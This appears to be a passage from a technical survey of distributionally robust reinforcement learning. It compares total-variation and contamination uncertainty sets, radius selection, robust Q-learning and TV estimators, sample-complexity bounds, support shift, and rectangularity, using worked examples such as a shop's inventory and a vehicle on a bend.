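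Given the current stock and the order, demand alone determines the next stock level, so the probability of any set of next stock levels is the probability of the demands that lead to it. If a change in the demand distribution shifts the probability of every set of demands by at most ρ, the probability of any set of next stock levels also shifts by at most ρ. The designer can estimate ρ from sales records, for example by comparing demand in different years, and use it directly in the robust Bellman equation.

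For a sense of scale, suppose daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 5 units. A rise in the mean to 5.5 units is a TV shift of about 0.09.

The transition probabilities may shift less than the demand distribution does, because every demand that pushes the backlog past its limit leads to the same fail state. Moving probability among those demands doesn't change the transition probabilities.

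Costs in this model depend on both the order and the next stock level, so Lu and colleagues move the reward inside the worst-case expectation. The adversary then chooses the distribution that is worst for current and future costs combined.

The resulting TV set is larger than the problem requires. If the shop holds 20 units and demand never exceeds 10, it cannot run out in one period, but the set still allows a jump to the fail state with probability ρ. Rectangularity adds more pessimism, because the shift in demand can depend on the shop's stock and order size, which its customers usually do not know. Lu and colleagues accept the extra pessimism because the lower bound remains valid and their learning method does not need a new kind of set.

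A contamination radius also carries over from demand to the next stock level. If an unknown process, such as panic buying, determines demand on one day in 20, it also determines the next stock level on one day in 20.

### Validation on shifted environments

In many applications, no single variable explains the shift and there is no data from the deployed environment. Practitioners then commonly train policies with several radii, test them in deliberately changed environments, and keep the radius whose policy performs best.

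Qu and colleagues write that ρ should in theory come from a prior estimate of the model uncertainty, but they select it by validation. They train in a simulated building with the hot, dry climate of Tucson and validate in the humid climates of Tampa and Honolulu. They evaluate the policies in all three climates and in those of El Paso, Seattle and New York. The last three are a fairer test because the results in Tampa and Honolulu helped select the radius.

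A radius chosen this way is a tuning parameter and does not measure the shift. A policy trained with ρ = 0.05 may do well in Honolulu even if the building's transition probabilities there differ from Tucson's by much more than 0.05. In that case, the robust value does not guarantee any level of performance in Honolulu.

A designer who wants the guarantee can validate it directly. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this with a different kind of uncertainty set, in a one-step purchasing problem where each unit of shortage costs 20 times as much as a unit bought. For each candidate radius, the method computes the best robust decision and its worst-case loss, then checks how often the loss on batches of validation data stays within that limit. If no candidate meets the target frequency, the method keeps doubling the largest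 radius until one does.

The reinforcement-learning version would compare each policy's robust value with its average return in the validation environments. A larger radius makes the bound easier to meet for a fixed policy. But it can produce a new policy that has a lower return in some of those environments, so the designer should recompute and recheck the policy at every radius.

Validation can cover only the shifts that the designer thinks to simulate. A radius that performs well in test environments without a burst tire may still be too small to protect against one.

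### Reusing a radius for the other set

A contamination radius is safe to reuse for TV, because the TV set contains the ρ-contamination set of the same radius.

Reusing a TV radius for a contamination set can fail badly. In the shop example, when mean demand rises from 5 to 5.5, the probability of a day with no demand falls by 39%, so a contamination set needs a radius of at least 0.39 to contain a shift that TV covers at 0.09. If mean demand falls to 4.5 instead, the TV distance is again about 0.09, but a contamination set of demand distributions needs a radius of 1. This is because very high demands, although already rare, become less likely by a factor that approaches zero as demand increases.

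A radius obtained from the L1 inequality or from a demand study therefore applies only to the TV set. A radius chosen by validation applies only to the set used in training, so switching sets requires repeating the validation.

### The cost of a radius that is too large

The first cost is a weaker guarantee. Moving a probability of ρ lowers the expected value of the next state by at most ρ times the gap between the best and worst robust values. Adding up these losses over all discounted steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, shows that a policy's robust value is below its nominal value by at most

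1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ρ))

The largest loss in value equals the amount by which the radius shortens the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, where nominal values can reach 100, this loss is 9 at ρ = 0.001, 50 at ρ = 0.01 and 91 at ρ = 0.1. A vehicle that earns 1 at every step in the nominal model, and nothing after a breakdown, has exactly this loss under either uncertainty set.

*Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (Neufeld and Sester, 2024) proves a similar limit for Wasserstein sets, which measure how far probability moves as well as how much. The limit grows in proportion to the radius and does not depend on the number of states. It requires rewards and transition probabilities to change gradually between nearby states, a condition that a sudden crash can violate.

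The second drawback of a larger radius is lost reward, and the loss can come all at once. In the earlier choice between two parcels, the robust policy switches to the nearby one when the radius passes about 0.058. If the nominal model was right, the switch loses 0.81 in reward, and raising the radius further loses no more. Validation on a coarse grid of radii can miss such a threshold. Qu and colleagues saw the test win rate in a combat game rise and then fall as ρ grew.

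Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, report that a large fixed radius can also make learning unstable, because the agent learns from greatly reduced values. They use sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, and raise the radius gradually during training. They choose each radius by balancing the performance currently lost to extra robustness against closeness to a target radius. Across several simulated control tasks, their method's average return under perturbations was 24.1% higher than that of the methods they compared it with.

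The designer must still choose the target radius. The rule can also settle below it, since the pull toward the target weakens as the radius approaches it, while robustness still reduces performance. The final policy may then be trained for a smaller uncertainty set than the designer intended, so any claimed guarantee should use the radius that training reached.

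## Learning the worst case from nominal samples

A learning algorithm usually observes transitions only from the nominal model, but the robust Bellman equation requires a worst case over models the algorithm never samples. Under ρ-contamination, a single nominal transition gives an unbiased estimate of that worst case. Under TV, the same one-transition estimate gives the ρ-contamination worst case instead, so the algorithm needs a better estimator. With either set, the worst case may also depend on states that the nominal environment never reaches, a problem that no estimator can solve.

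### Robust Q-learning for contamination

Q-learning stores an action value Q(s,a) for each state and action, which is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterward. The value of a state, V(s), is its highest action value. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s,a) a small step toward the target r + γV(s′). The target is noisy, but its average over s′ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

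The contamination version uses the target

r + γ[(1−ρ)V(s′) + ρ min V]

This works because the worst-case expectation is 1−ρ times the nominal mean plus a constant, so it is linear in P0. Replacing the nominal mean with the value of one observed next state therefore leaves the average unchanged. At the bend with ρ = 0.1, the bracket is 3.6 after a slow exit, 5.4 after a normal one and 9.0 after a fast one. The average of these values, weighted by the nominal probabilities, is 5.4, which is the exact worst case.

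Wang and Zou derive the same target by treating the observed next state as an estimate of the whole nominal distribution and drawing a contamination set around it. Their algorithm follows one long run of the nominal environment under a fixed exploratory policy and repeats three steps, written here for rewards instead of costs:

1. Take an action a in the current state s and observe r and s′.
2. Find min V, the lowest current value of any state.
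3. Replace Q(s,a) with (1−α)Q(s,a) + α{r + γ[(1−ρ)V(s′) + ρ min V]}, where α is the step size.

Suppose the current action value of taking the bend is 5, the immediate reward is zero, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. A fast exit gives a target of 0.99 × 9.0 = 8.91 and raises the action value to 5.39. Like ordinary Q-learning, the algorithm stores one number per state-action pair, whereas a table of transition probabilities needs one for every possible next state of each pair.

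Wang and Zou prove that the action values converge to the optimal robust ones with probability 1 if the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. The exploratory policy must also keep trying every action in every state. For an error of order ε in every action value, they show that the number of steps only needs to be about

1/(μ(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ(1−γ))

up to constants and logarithms. Here μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair, and t_mix is the mixing time, roughly how long the starting state keeps influencing where the agent is. A 2020 bound for ordinary Q-learning has the same form, so robustness costs at most a constant factor.

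We can get a better bound from the equivalence with discounting. Let γ′ = γ(1−ρ). We can learn W by running ordinary Q-learning with discount factor γ′, then add the constant γρ min W/(1−γ). This conversion multiplies errors by at most (1−γ′)/(1−γ), so W must be more accurate than V by that factor. Even so, the first term of the bound becomes 1/(μ(1−γ′)³(1−γ)²ε²), which is about 1,300 times smaller than before at γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1.

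### A single sample gives the wrong TV answer

Suppose an algorithm again treats one observed next state as the whole nominal distribution, but uses a TV set around it. The estimated model is deterministic, and the TV and contamination sets are identical around a deterministic model, so the estimate is still (1−ρ)V(s′) + ρ min V. At the bend, this estimate averages 5.4, while the TV worst case is 5.0. An algorithm that updates this way solves the contamination problem, even if its designer intended a TV set.

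The missing 0.4 is the loss from deleting the best outcomes. One sample is not enough to determine whether the observed outcome is among the best, so the algorithm uses an adversary that removes a fraction ρ of every outcome's probability.

More samples reduce the error. Suppose the algorithm observes n next states and computes the exact TV worst case for their frequencies. We can calculate the average result at the bend for ρ = 0.1:

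| Samples per estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 5.26 |
| 8 | 5.17 |
| 100 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 |

*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) describes this bias as the main obstacle to learning with most uncertainty sets other than contamination. For TV, the dual formula explains the direction of the bias. At any fixed threshold η, the dual expression is linear in P0, so samples estimate it without bias. But the algorithm chooses the η that maximizes the expression on its own sample, and the average of such maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. On average, the estimate is therefore either too high or exactly right. Overestimation is more dangerous than underestimation because an inflated robust value may not be a valid lower bound.

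### Better estimators for TV

The most direct approach is to collect many samples of every state-action pair, estimate the nominal model from their frequencies and solve the robust Bellman equation for that estimate. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) analyze this method, which they call distributionally robust value iteration, in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. Its bias shrinks as the dataset grows, but the algorithm must store the estimated model.

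An algorithm can instead learn the threshold η. For a fixed η, one next state gives an unbiased estimate of the dual expression:

η − (η − V(s′))₊ − ρ(η − min V)₊

At the bend with η = 8, this is 3.2 after a slow exit, 5.2 after a normal one and 7.2 after a fast one. The average is 5.0, the correct TV worst case.

The algorithm finds a suitable η by following the slope of the expression. When η is above min V, the slope is 1−ρ if V(s′) is at least η, and −ρ otherwise. The algorithm therefore raises η by a small multiple of 1−ρ in the first case and lowers it by the same multiple of ρ in the second. These steps balance on average when a share ρ of outcomes is at or above η, which is then the value at which the adversary stops deleting.

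This method stores one extra number, η, for each state-action pair. If the algorithm tests η on fresh samples, a poor choice makes the estimate too low on average. Learning η is difficult because the best value changes as V changes during training.

Multilevel Monte Carlo avoids storing either a model or a threshold. It starts from the biased one-sample estimate and adds a random correction whose average cancels the bias. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues compute each estimate as follows:

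1. Pick a random level N, where level n has probability Ψ(1−Ψ)ⁿ for some fixed Ψ between 0 and 1.
2. Sample 2^(N+1) next states and compute the TV worst case three times: from all the samples, from the even-numbered half and from the odd-numbered half.
3. Subtract the average of the two half-sample results from the full-sample result, then divide by the probability of level N.
4. Add the worst case computed from the first sample alone.

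At the bend, the last step contributes 5.40 on average. Level 0 compares two samples with one, so it contributes 5.33 − 5.40 = −0.07. Level 1 contributes another −0.07 and level 2 −0.09. The algorithm divides each correction by its level's probability, so every level gets its full weight on average, however rarely it is picked. Over all levels the corrections add up to −0.40, which brings the average to 5.0.

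However, each level uses twice as many samples as the one below it. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) shows that earlier versions with Ψ below ½ need infinitely many samples per estimate on average. Raising Ψ above ½ makes the average number of samples finite, but the variance can then be infinite because the algorithm divides by the very small probabilities of high levels.

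Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal set Ψ to ½ and cap the level at N_max, which reduces the average number of samples to N_max + 2. The capped estimate has the same average as a plain estimate from 2^(N_max+1) samples. With a cap of 9, for example, the estimate uses 11 samples on average and at most 1,024, and its average at the bend is within 0.02 of the true worst case.

Their bound on the remaining bias is 6(1 + 1/ρ)2^(−N_max/2) times the range of V. The factor 1 + 1/ρ, which makes the bound large for small radii, seems to be an artifact of the proof. By the dual formula, moving the nominal distribution by a TV distance d changes the worst case by at most d times the range of V, whatever the radius.

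### Why a larger radius can need fewer samples

Robust learning might seem to need more data than ordinary learning, because the policy has to work in more environments. Shi and colleagues prove that this is false for TV sets. They assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the algorithm requests. With S states and A actions, and for small enough ε, finding a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best takes about

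SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min{1/(1−γ), 1/ρ}

samples, up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem. Ordinary learning needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. The two numbers agree when ρ is below 1−γ. Above that, the robust problem needs fewer samples by a factor of ρ/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1.

The saving in data comes from the limited range of robust values, which is at most about 1/ρ. An error in an estimated transition probability matters less when the possible next states have similar values. The saving also depends on the shape of the set. Shi and colleagues show that sets based on chi-square divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, can require far more data than ordinary learning.

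Contamination has the same upper bound as TV, and we can again derive it from the equivalence with discounting. Learning W to within e takes about SA/((1−γ′)³e²) samples, and learning the robust value to within ε requires e = ε(1−γ)/(1−γ′). Substituting gives about SA/((1−γ′)(1−γ)²ε²) samples, where 1/(1−γ′) is roughly the smaller of 1/(1−γ) and 1/ρ when γ is close to 1.

These results hold ε fixed in units of reward. A larger radius also narrows the range of values, so the same ε is a looser accuracy requirement relative to that range. If ε is a fixed fraction of 1/ρ, the formula instead grows in proportion to ρ once ρ exceeds 1−γ.

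### Support shift defeats interactive learning

A generative model can place the agent in any state, but many learners have to start each episode from the same state and can reach others only through the nominal environment's transitions. Lu and colleagues prove that such a learner can fail completely with a TV uncertainty set, even in a problem with two states.

The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad state. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state, which the agent never leaves under the nominal model. From the bad state at step 2, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The learner does not know which action has the higher probability. The radius ρ is at most q.

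The worst-case model moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ after the first step. In the bad state, the better action has robust value p−ρ and the other has q−ρ. The learner never visits the bad state during training, so it can only guess which action is better. Averaged over the two possibilities, guessing loses at least ρ(p−q)/2 in robust value per episode.

Lu and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy used, summed over episodes. After K episodes, the regret is at least ρ(p−q)K/2. Chaining H copies of the example gives regret of order ρHK. The average loss per episode therefore does not approach zero as K grows.

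The same failure occurs under contamination. The nominal model is deterministic in the good state, so the contamination adversary can cause the same move to the bad state as the TV adversary. In the bad state, contamination multiplies both actions' success probabilities by 1−ρ, which reduces their difference to (1−ρ)(p−q). The regret is therefore at least ρ(1−ρ)(p−q)K/2. With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.036 per episode, compared with 0.04 under TV.

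The unbiased one-sample target does not help because it includes min V, and the learner has no data about the state where V is lowest. Wang and Zou's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the exploratory policy visits every state-action pair. That assumption fails in this example, where μ is zero, so their sample bound is infinite.

Lu and colleagues call the problem the curse of support shift. It remains even if the nominal model can reach every state. For example, if the good state led to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), a learner with H = 30 would need about a billion attempts to see the bad state once. Lu and colleagues also report that a 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues claimed much lower regret for nominal models that can reach every state, but that a lemma is misused in its proof.

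The f-divergence convention removes the difficulty in the original example, where the nominal probability of reaching the bad state is zero, but the difficulty remains if that probability is 2^(−H).

A simpler solution, if the designer controls the simulator, is to start some episodes in the bad state. With enough of these episodes, the learner can find out which action is better, but the designer has to know which states to include.

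### Fail states and the vanishing minimum

Lu and colleagues show that interactive learning becomes possible under the vanishing minimal value assumption, which requires the lowest optimal robust value across all states to be zero. When rewards are nonnegative, the assumption holds if there is a fail state or any group of zero-reward states that the nominal model never leaves.

The assumption can also hold without a fail state. Suppose a two-step task gives reward 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the nominal probability of moving from the zero-reward state to the other is ρ. The TV adversary can remove that transition entirely, so the zero-reward state has robust value 0. Under contamination, the adversary can remove only a fraction ρ of the transition's probability, so the state's robust value is ρ(1−ρ), or 0.09 at ρ = 0.1. The task therefore meets the assumption under TV but not under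 contamination.

When the minimum is zero, the TV worst case becomes

min_{Q in TV set} E_Q[V] = (1−ρ) × min_{Q in B} E_Q[V]

where B contains the distributions that satisfy Q(s′) ≤ P0(s′)/(1−ρ) at every state. This bounded-ratio set excludes every state with zero nominal probability, and it can raise other probabilities by only a factor of 1/(1−ρ).

This makes learning possible because the learner's mistakes in states it rarely sees have little effect on the robust value. A path of t steps is at most (1−ρ)^(−t) times as likely under a model from B as under the nominal model. The factor 1−ρ in front of the worst case accumulates to (1−ρ)^t over those steps, which cancels the increase. A state's weight in the robust value is therefore at most the probability that the nominal environment visits it.

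Lu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called OPROVI-TV, which repeats the following steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the nominal model from the transitions observed so far.
2. Compute upper and lower estimates of each robust action value from the dual formula with min V set to zero. A bonus widens the gap between them for actions with little data.
3. Follow the policy with the highest upper estimates, which encourages the agent to try uncertain actions, and record the new transitions.

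The algorithm also caps the upper estimates at min{H, 1/ρ}, the largest value possible under the assumption. Its regret after K episodes is at most of order

√(min{H, 1/ρ} H²SAK)

up to logarithms. The average regret per episode therefore falls toward zero. For small enough ε, about min{H, 1/ρ}H²SA/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best robust value. At ρ = 0 this matches the best possible rate for ordinary learning, H³SA/ε². With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is ten times lower.

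The proof again uses the limited range of robust values. The variance of the next state's value, summed over an episode, is on average of order H × min{H, 1/ρ}, whereas using only the fact that values are at most H would give a bound of order H³.

The equivalence also works in reverse. Suppose a designer wants protection against the bounded-ratio set B itself, in a task with a discount factor γ of at most 1−ρ. Lu and colleagues add an artificial fail state, multiply the undiscounted reward at step h by (γ/(1−ρ))^(h−1), and run OPROVI-TV with a TV set of radius ρ. The nominal environment never enters the fail state, so the simulator can be used for training unchanged.

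Adding a fail state to a TV or contamination problem, however, changes the problem being solved. In the two-state example, it would give the adversary a worse destination than the bad state, so the learner could achieve the best robust value without knowing what to do in the bad state. The robust value would remain a valid lower bound, but if the deployed environment sent the agent to the bad state, the agent would still have to guess how to act.

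Setting min V to zero keeps the lower bound valid when rewards are nonnegative, because the true minimum cannot be below zero. If rewards can be negative, a state that training never reaches may have a negative value, so the calculated bound can be too high.

### Average-reward guarantees

Without discounting, the usual proof that value iteration converges fails, because a pass may not shrink the largest error. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues designed algorithms for the long-run average reward that use the one-sample estimator for contamination sets and multilevel Monte Carlo for TV sets. They proved that the algorithms converge, but not how fast.

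In 2025, Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal bounded the number of samples needed to estimate a given policy's robust average reward. They show that each pass still shrinks the differences between states' errors by some factor κ below 1. For both sets, about SA·t_mix²/((1−κ)²ε²) samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes that under every model in the set, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and does not follow a fixed cycle. A fail state violates this assumption. The TV adversary can also violate it by deleting every transition into some state, if those transitions have probability at most ρ.

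Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, need much less for TV. They prove that at any positive radius, the best robust average reward is the same from every starting state, with no condition on how the nominal states connect. Intuitively, the adversary can send the agent from any state to any other with probability ρ. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes about

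SA·h²/(p²ε²)

samples, where p is the smallest positive nominal probability and h is the range of the relative values, which measure how much a better starting state adds to total reward. Estimating only the best average reward takes SA·h²/(pε²).

The number of samples needed grows quickly as p shrinks. If some transition has probability 0.01, the factor 1/p² is 10,000. Lu, Chen and Si list a 2026 result by Yang and colleagues that doesn't depend on p and needs about SA(h + ρh²)/ε² samples, but it assumes a unichain condition, meaning there is a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting. Under TV, h is at most 1/ρ by the same argument that limits robust values, so SA(h + ρh²)/ε² is at most 2SA/(ρε²).

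For contamination, we can derive a similar bound without either condition. The optimal robust average reward is ρ min W, where W is the ordinary optimal value with discount factor 1−ρ, so estimating W to within ε/ρ gives the average reward to within ε. Ordinary learning can do this with about SA/(ρε²) samples from a generative model.

### Tree search and function approximation

The methods so far store a value for every state, which is impossible in large problems. Monte Carlo tree search avoids this by planning only from the current state. It simulates many futures, arranges the states it reaches in a tree, and runs more simulations for promising actions.

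*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) develops a robust version of Monte Carlo tree search for TV and several other sets. At each node, the algorithm estimates the nominal rewards and transitions from its simulations and computes the worst case over a set around these estimates. It then combines the action values with a power mean, an average that can give extra weight to high values. After n simulated runs, the error at the current state is of order 1/√n, the same rate as ordinary tree search.

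Under contamination with a uniform radius and known rewards, ordinary tree search with discount factor γ(1−ρ) finds the robust action. With either uncertainty set, simulated runs contain only states that the nominal simulator reaches. If the simulator leaves out crashes, the designer has to supply the value of a crash separately.

Function approximation replaces the table of values with a formula that has adjustable weights. Wang and Zou use the simplest case, in which a state's value is a weighted sum of known features, to evaluate a given policy under contamination. The slope of min V jumps when a different state becomes the lowest, so they replace min V with a smooth approximation. This changes the robust value by at most γρ ln S/((1−γ)c), where c controls how closely the approximation follows the true minimum. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, reducing this bound to 0.1 requires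 c to be about 680.

The algorithm approaches a stationary point of a measure of Bellman error, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero. After T steps, the squared gradient norm is of order (log T)/√T. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the tabular case, because a stationary point need not minimize the error. Each step also sums over every state to compute the smooth minimum.

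A fail state removes that sum by fixing min V at zero. Lu and colleagues say Panaganti and colleagues (2022) introduced the fail-state assumption for this computational reason, in learning from a fixed dataset. Later work used it for interactive learning with linear approximation. Lu and colleagues report that Ghosh and colleagues extended interactive robust learning to general function approximation in 2025.

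## Structured and adversarial shifts: what each set can represent

Even the best robust policy for an uncertainty set may leave the agent unprepared, because the deployed environment may lie outside the set. Whether it does depends largely on the cause of the shift. In an adversarial shift, an opponent or a fault picks the next state on some steps, and the nominal model holds on the rest. In a structured shift, one cause changes many transitions together. Hwang and Hong list mass, friction, sensor noise and floor type as possible differences between a real robot and its simulator. A change in friction, for example, affects nearly every movement the robot makes.

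We can compare how the two sets represent a shift by finding the smallest radius at which each contains the shifted distribution. For the TV set, this radius is the TV distance between the nominal and shifted distributions. For the ρ-contamination set, it is the largest fraction by which the shift reduces any outcome's nominal probability.

### Attacks, resets and outliers

Suppose an attacker controls the vehicle's steering on 2% of steps, chosen at random. The next state then comes from P0 98% of the time and from a distribution the attacker chooses 2% of the time, so the contamination set contains this shift at ρ = 0.02. Wang and Zou recommended the set for such random perturbations and adversarial attacks. The TV set of the same radius also contains this shift, along with many that the contamination set excludes.

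The match depends on the attacker's timing. If the attacks come exactly when the vehicle would otherwise leave the bend at high speed, fast exits disappear, as they do with the speed limiter. The TV set then contains the shift at ρ = 0.1, but the contamination set contains it only at ρ = 1.

An attacker who attacks once in every 100-step run may also wait until the bend to do it. The average attack rate is then 1%, but the rate at the bend is 100%, so both sets may need a radius of 1 there. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a "lightning does not strike twice" model for this case, in which transitions can depart from the nominal model at most k times in a run. The planner includes the number of past departures in the state, which requires k+1 copies of every state.

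Suppose the vehicle earns 1 per step and each attack stops it for five steps. With one attack allowed, the worst total over 100 steps is 95. With a radius of 1 at every state, the adversary could stop the vehicle after its first step and keep it stopped, for a total of 1. The limited-attack model assumes that the agent can detect when a departure occurs, which is plausible for hijacked steering but not for a slight change in probabilities.

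Contamination can also represent resets. If a software fault returns a robot to its starting position on 1% of steps, ν puts all its probability on that position. The worst-case calculation instead puts all of ν on the lowest-value state. With a nominal mean of 60, a starting position worth 50 and a fail state worth 0, the resets lower the expected next-state value by 0.1, but the worst case lowers it by 0.6. A designer who knows the rate and destination of the resets can add them to the nominal model.

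A contamination set can represent outliers that occur at deployment, such as a day of panic buying in the shop. Outliers in the training data require a different set, because the nominal model already includes them.

### Favorable outcomes that disappear

A contamination set must have radius 1 to include the complete loss of a favorable outcome, and even a partial loss can require a large radius. If a shortcut goes from being open on 5% of trips to 2.5%, the TV distance is 0.025, but the contamination radius must be at least 0.5. Halving the probability would require the same radius if the shortcut had been open on only one trip in a million.

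The TV set is therefore the natural choice for closed gates, withdrawn discounts and other lost opportunities, including structured ones. If roadworks close every shortcut in a district, for example, the TV set contains the change as long as no single transition loses more than ρ in probability.

### A small drift in noisy transitions

Many structured shifts move a whole distribution slightly. Suppose the vehicle's next position is Gaussian, and lower friction carries the vehicle 0.1 standard deviations further than the simulator predicts.

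The nominal and shifted curves cross halfway between their means, 0.05 standard deviations above the nominal mean. The shifted curve is higher everywhere above that point, so landing above it is the event whose probability changes most. That probability rises from 0.480 to 0.520, so the TV distance is about 0.04. For a drift of d standard deviations, the distance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

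At x standard deviations from the nominal mean, the ratio of the shifted density to the nominal one is e^(0.1x − 0.005). A contamination set of radius ρ contains only distributions for which this ratio is at least 1 − ρ everywhere. The ratio approaches zero far behind the mean, so no contamination set with a radius below 1 contains the drift.

If the standard deviation instead grows by 10%, the density ratio is lowest at the mean, where it is 1/1.1, or 0.909, so the contamination radius is about 0.09. The two densities cross 1.048 nominal standard deviations from the mean on each side. The probability of landing between the crossings falls from 0.705 to 0.659, so the TV distance is about 0.046.

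The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| Change to the Gaussian | TV radius | Contamination radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.040 | 1 |
| Spread is 10% wider | 0.046 | 0.091 |
| Spread is 10% narrower | 0.051 | 1 |
| Mean moves by 0.1 and spread is 10% wider | 0.057 | 0.112 |

Adding noise to the drift increases the TV distance but allows a small contamination set to contain the shifted distribution, because the wider curve has more probability in its tails, which offsets what the drift removes there. A narrower curve has less probability in its tails and needs a contamination radius of 1, even though less noise usually makes the vehicle easier to control.

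The contamination radius of 1 for a pure drift comes from extremely rare positions. If both distributions are truncated three standard deviations from the nominal mean, the radius falls to about 0.26. A designer who accepts a small error could also use ρ = 0.2, which is still five times the TV radius. Moving 0.0004 of the probability would then bring the drifted distribution into the contamination set, so the worst-case expectation can exceed the true mean by at most 0.0004 times the range of values.

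The TV distance grows with the number of coordinates that drift. If a robot has 25 joints with independent noise and each drifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the combined drift is √25 × 0.1 = 0.5 standard deviations, and the TV distance is about 0.20. With 100 such joints, it is about 0.38.

### Drift in a deterministic simulator

The radius also depends on how noisy the simulator is. Suppose the real vehicle always travels 1 cm further than the simulator predicts:

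| Standard deviation of the noise | TV distance |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.04 |
| 1 cm | 0.38 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.68 |
| 0.1 cm | Above 0.999 |
| No noise | 1 |

Without noise, the simulator gives one position probability 1, and the real vehicle reaches a different position with certainty. The two distributions don't overlap, so the TV distance and the contamination radius are both 1. This holds for any drift that changes the next state, however small.

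A coarser description of the state can hide part of the drift. If the designer divides the road into 10 cm cells and positions are evenly spread within each cell, a 1 cm drift changes the next cell on about one step in ten. Both sets then contain the shift at ρ = 0.1, although the vehicle still drifts by 1 cm.

### When the lower bound holds anyway

A policy's robust value V is a lower bound on its true value whenever the deployed model is in the uncertainty set, but the bound can also hold when the model is outside it. Suppose that in every state the policy reaches, the mean of V at the next state is at least as high under the deployed model as in the set's worst case. Then V(s) is at most the immediate reward plus γ times the mean of V at the next state under the deployed model. Applying this inequality repeatedly along the run shows that V(s) is at most the policy's true value.

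The shift can therefore be far from P0, as long as its effect on V is mild. Suppose V falls by 1 for each standard deviation of drift, and the lowest value is 10 below the nominal mean. A drift of 0.1 standard deviations then lowers the mean by 0.1, while contamination lowers it by 10ρ. If this holds at every state, the bound is valid at ρ = 0.01, even though no contamination set with a radius below 1 contains the drift. The bound also holds at ρ = 0.04 for a deterministic drift from a state worth 50 to one worth 48, if the lowest value is 0.

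This argument helps only when the designer can limit the effect of the drift on V, and it fails where values change sharply. Beside a cliff, 1 cm can separate a state with value 50 from one with value 0. Even when the bound is valid, the policy may not suit the shift. With a uniform radius, contamination only shortens the planning horizon, so it does not train the vehicle to brake earlier on a slippery road.

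### Neither set measures distance between states

Drift is difficult for both sets because neither definition uses the distance between states. Renaming the states at random would leave every radius unchanged.

Suppose a robot in a corridor is heading for cell 5, and cell 10 is a cliff. The cliff has value 0 and every other cell has value 10. At ρ = 0.1, both sets allow a 10% chance of jumping five cells to the cliff, which gives a worst-case expectation of 9. Neither set allows the robot to drift one cell with probability 1, even though that would leave the expected value at 10.

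Wasserstein sets take distance into account, and they can limit either the average movement or every individual movement. Limiting the average to one cell allows the drift, but it also allows a 20% chance of jumping five cells, which lowers the worst-case expectation to 8. Limiting every movement to one cell still allows the drift but excludes the jump, so the worst-case expectation is 10.

### One cause, many worst cases

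Rectangularity creates a separate problem with structured shifts. Suppose a road has a cliff on the left along its first stretch and on the right along its second, and a steady crosswind blows from one side all day. The vehicle crashes with probability 0.2 on the stretch where the wind blows toward the cliff and is safe on the other, so it reaches the end with probability 0.8 whichever way the wind blows.

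A rectangular set allows the wind to blow toward the cliff on both stretches, which lowers the worst-case probability of reaching the end to 0.64. If a detour is safe with probability 0.7, the robust policy takes it, even though the road is safer under every steady wind. The gap widens with ten alternating stretches, where the vehicle reaches the end with probability 0.33 under a steady wind and 0.11 in the rectangular worst case.

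Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) raise this objection for medical models in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. A patient's genetics or demographics may affect how the illness develops in every health state, so an error in one estimated transition should come with related errors in the others. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that joint confidence regions also link transitions across states.

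*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a simple check for rectangularity. If the same unknown parameter, such as the wind direction, appears in the transitions out of two different states, the set is usually not rectangular, even in the weaker sense that requires independence only between states.

### The case for rectangularity

The rectangular bound is loose but valid. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual way to make a set rectangular, which is to replace each shared parameter with a separate copy for every state and action. The enlarged set contains every model in the original one, so its worst-case value cannot be higher. In the wind example, 0.64 is a valid lower bound on 0.8.

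In return, value iteration still works, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes, and a single policy is optimal wherever the agent starts. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that, among closed and convex uncertainty sets for problems with at least two states and two actions, only s-rectangular sets guarantee such a policy for all rewards and discount factors.

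A designer can also be wrong about the link between transitions. If the wind swirls in the valley and blows toward the cliff on both stretches, a set that contains only steady winds gives a guarantee of 0.8, but the true probability is 0.64. The rectangular set would have covered this case. Dropping rectangularity is therefore safest when something physical enforces the link, such as a single motor that drives every wheel.

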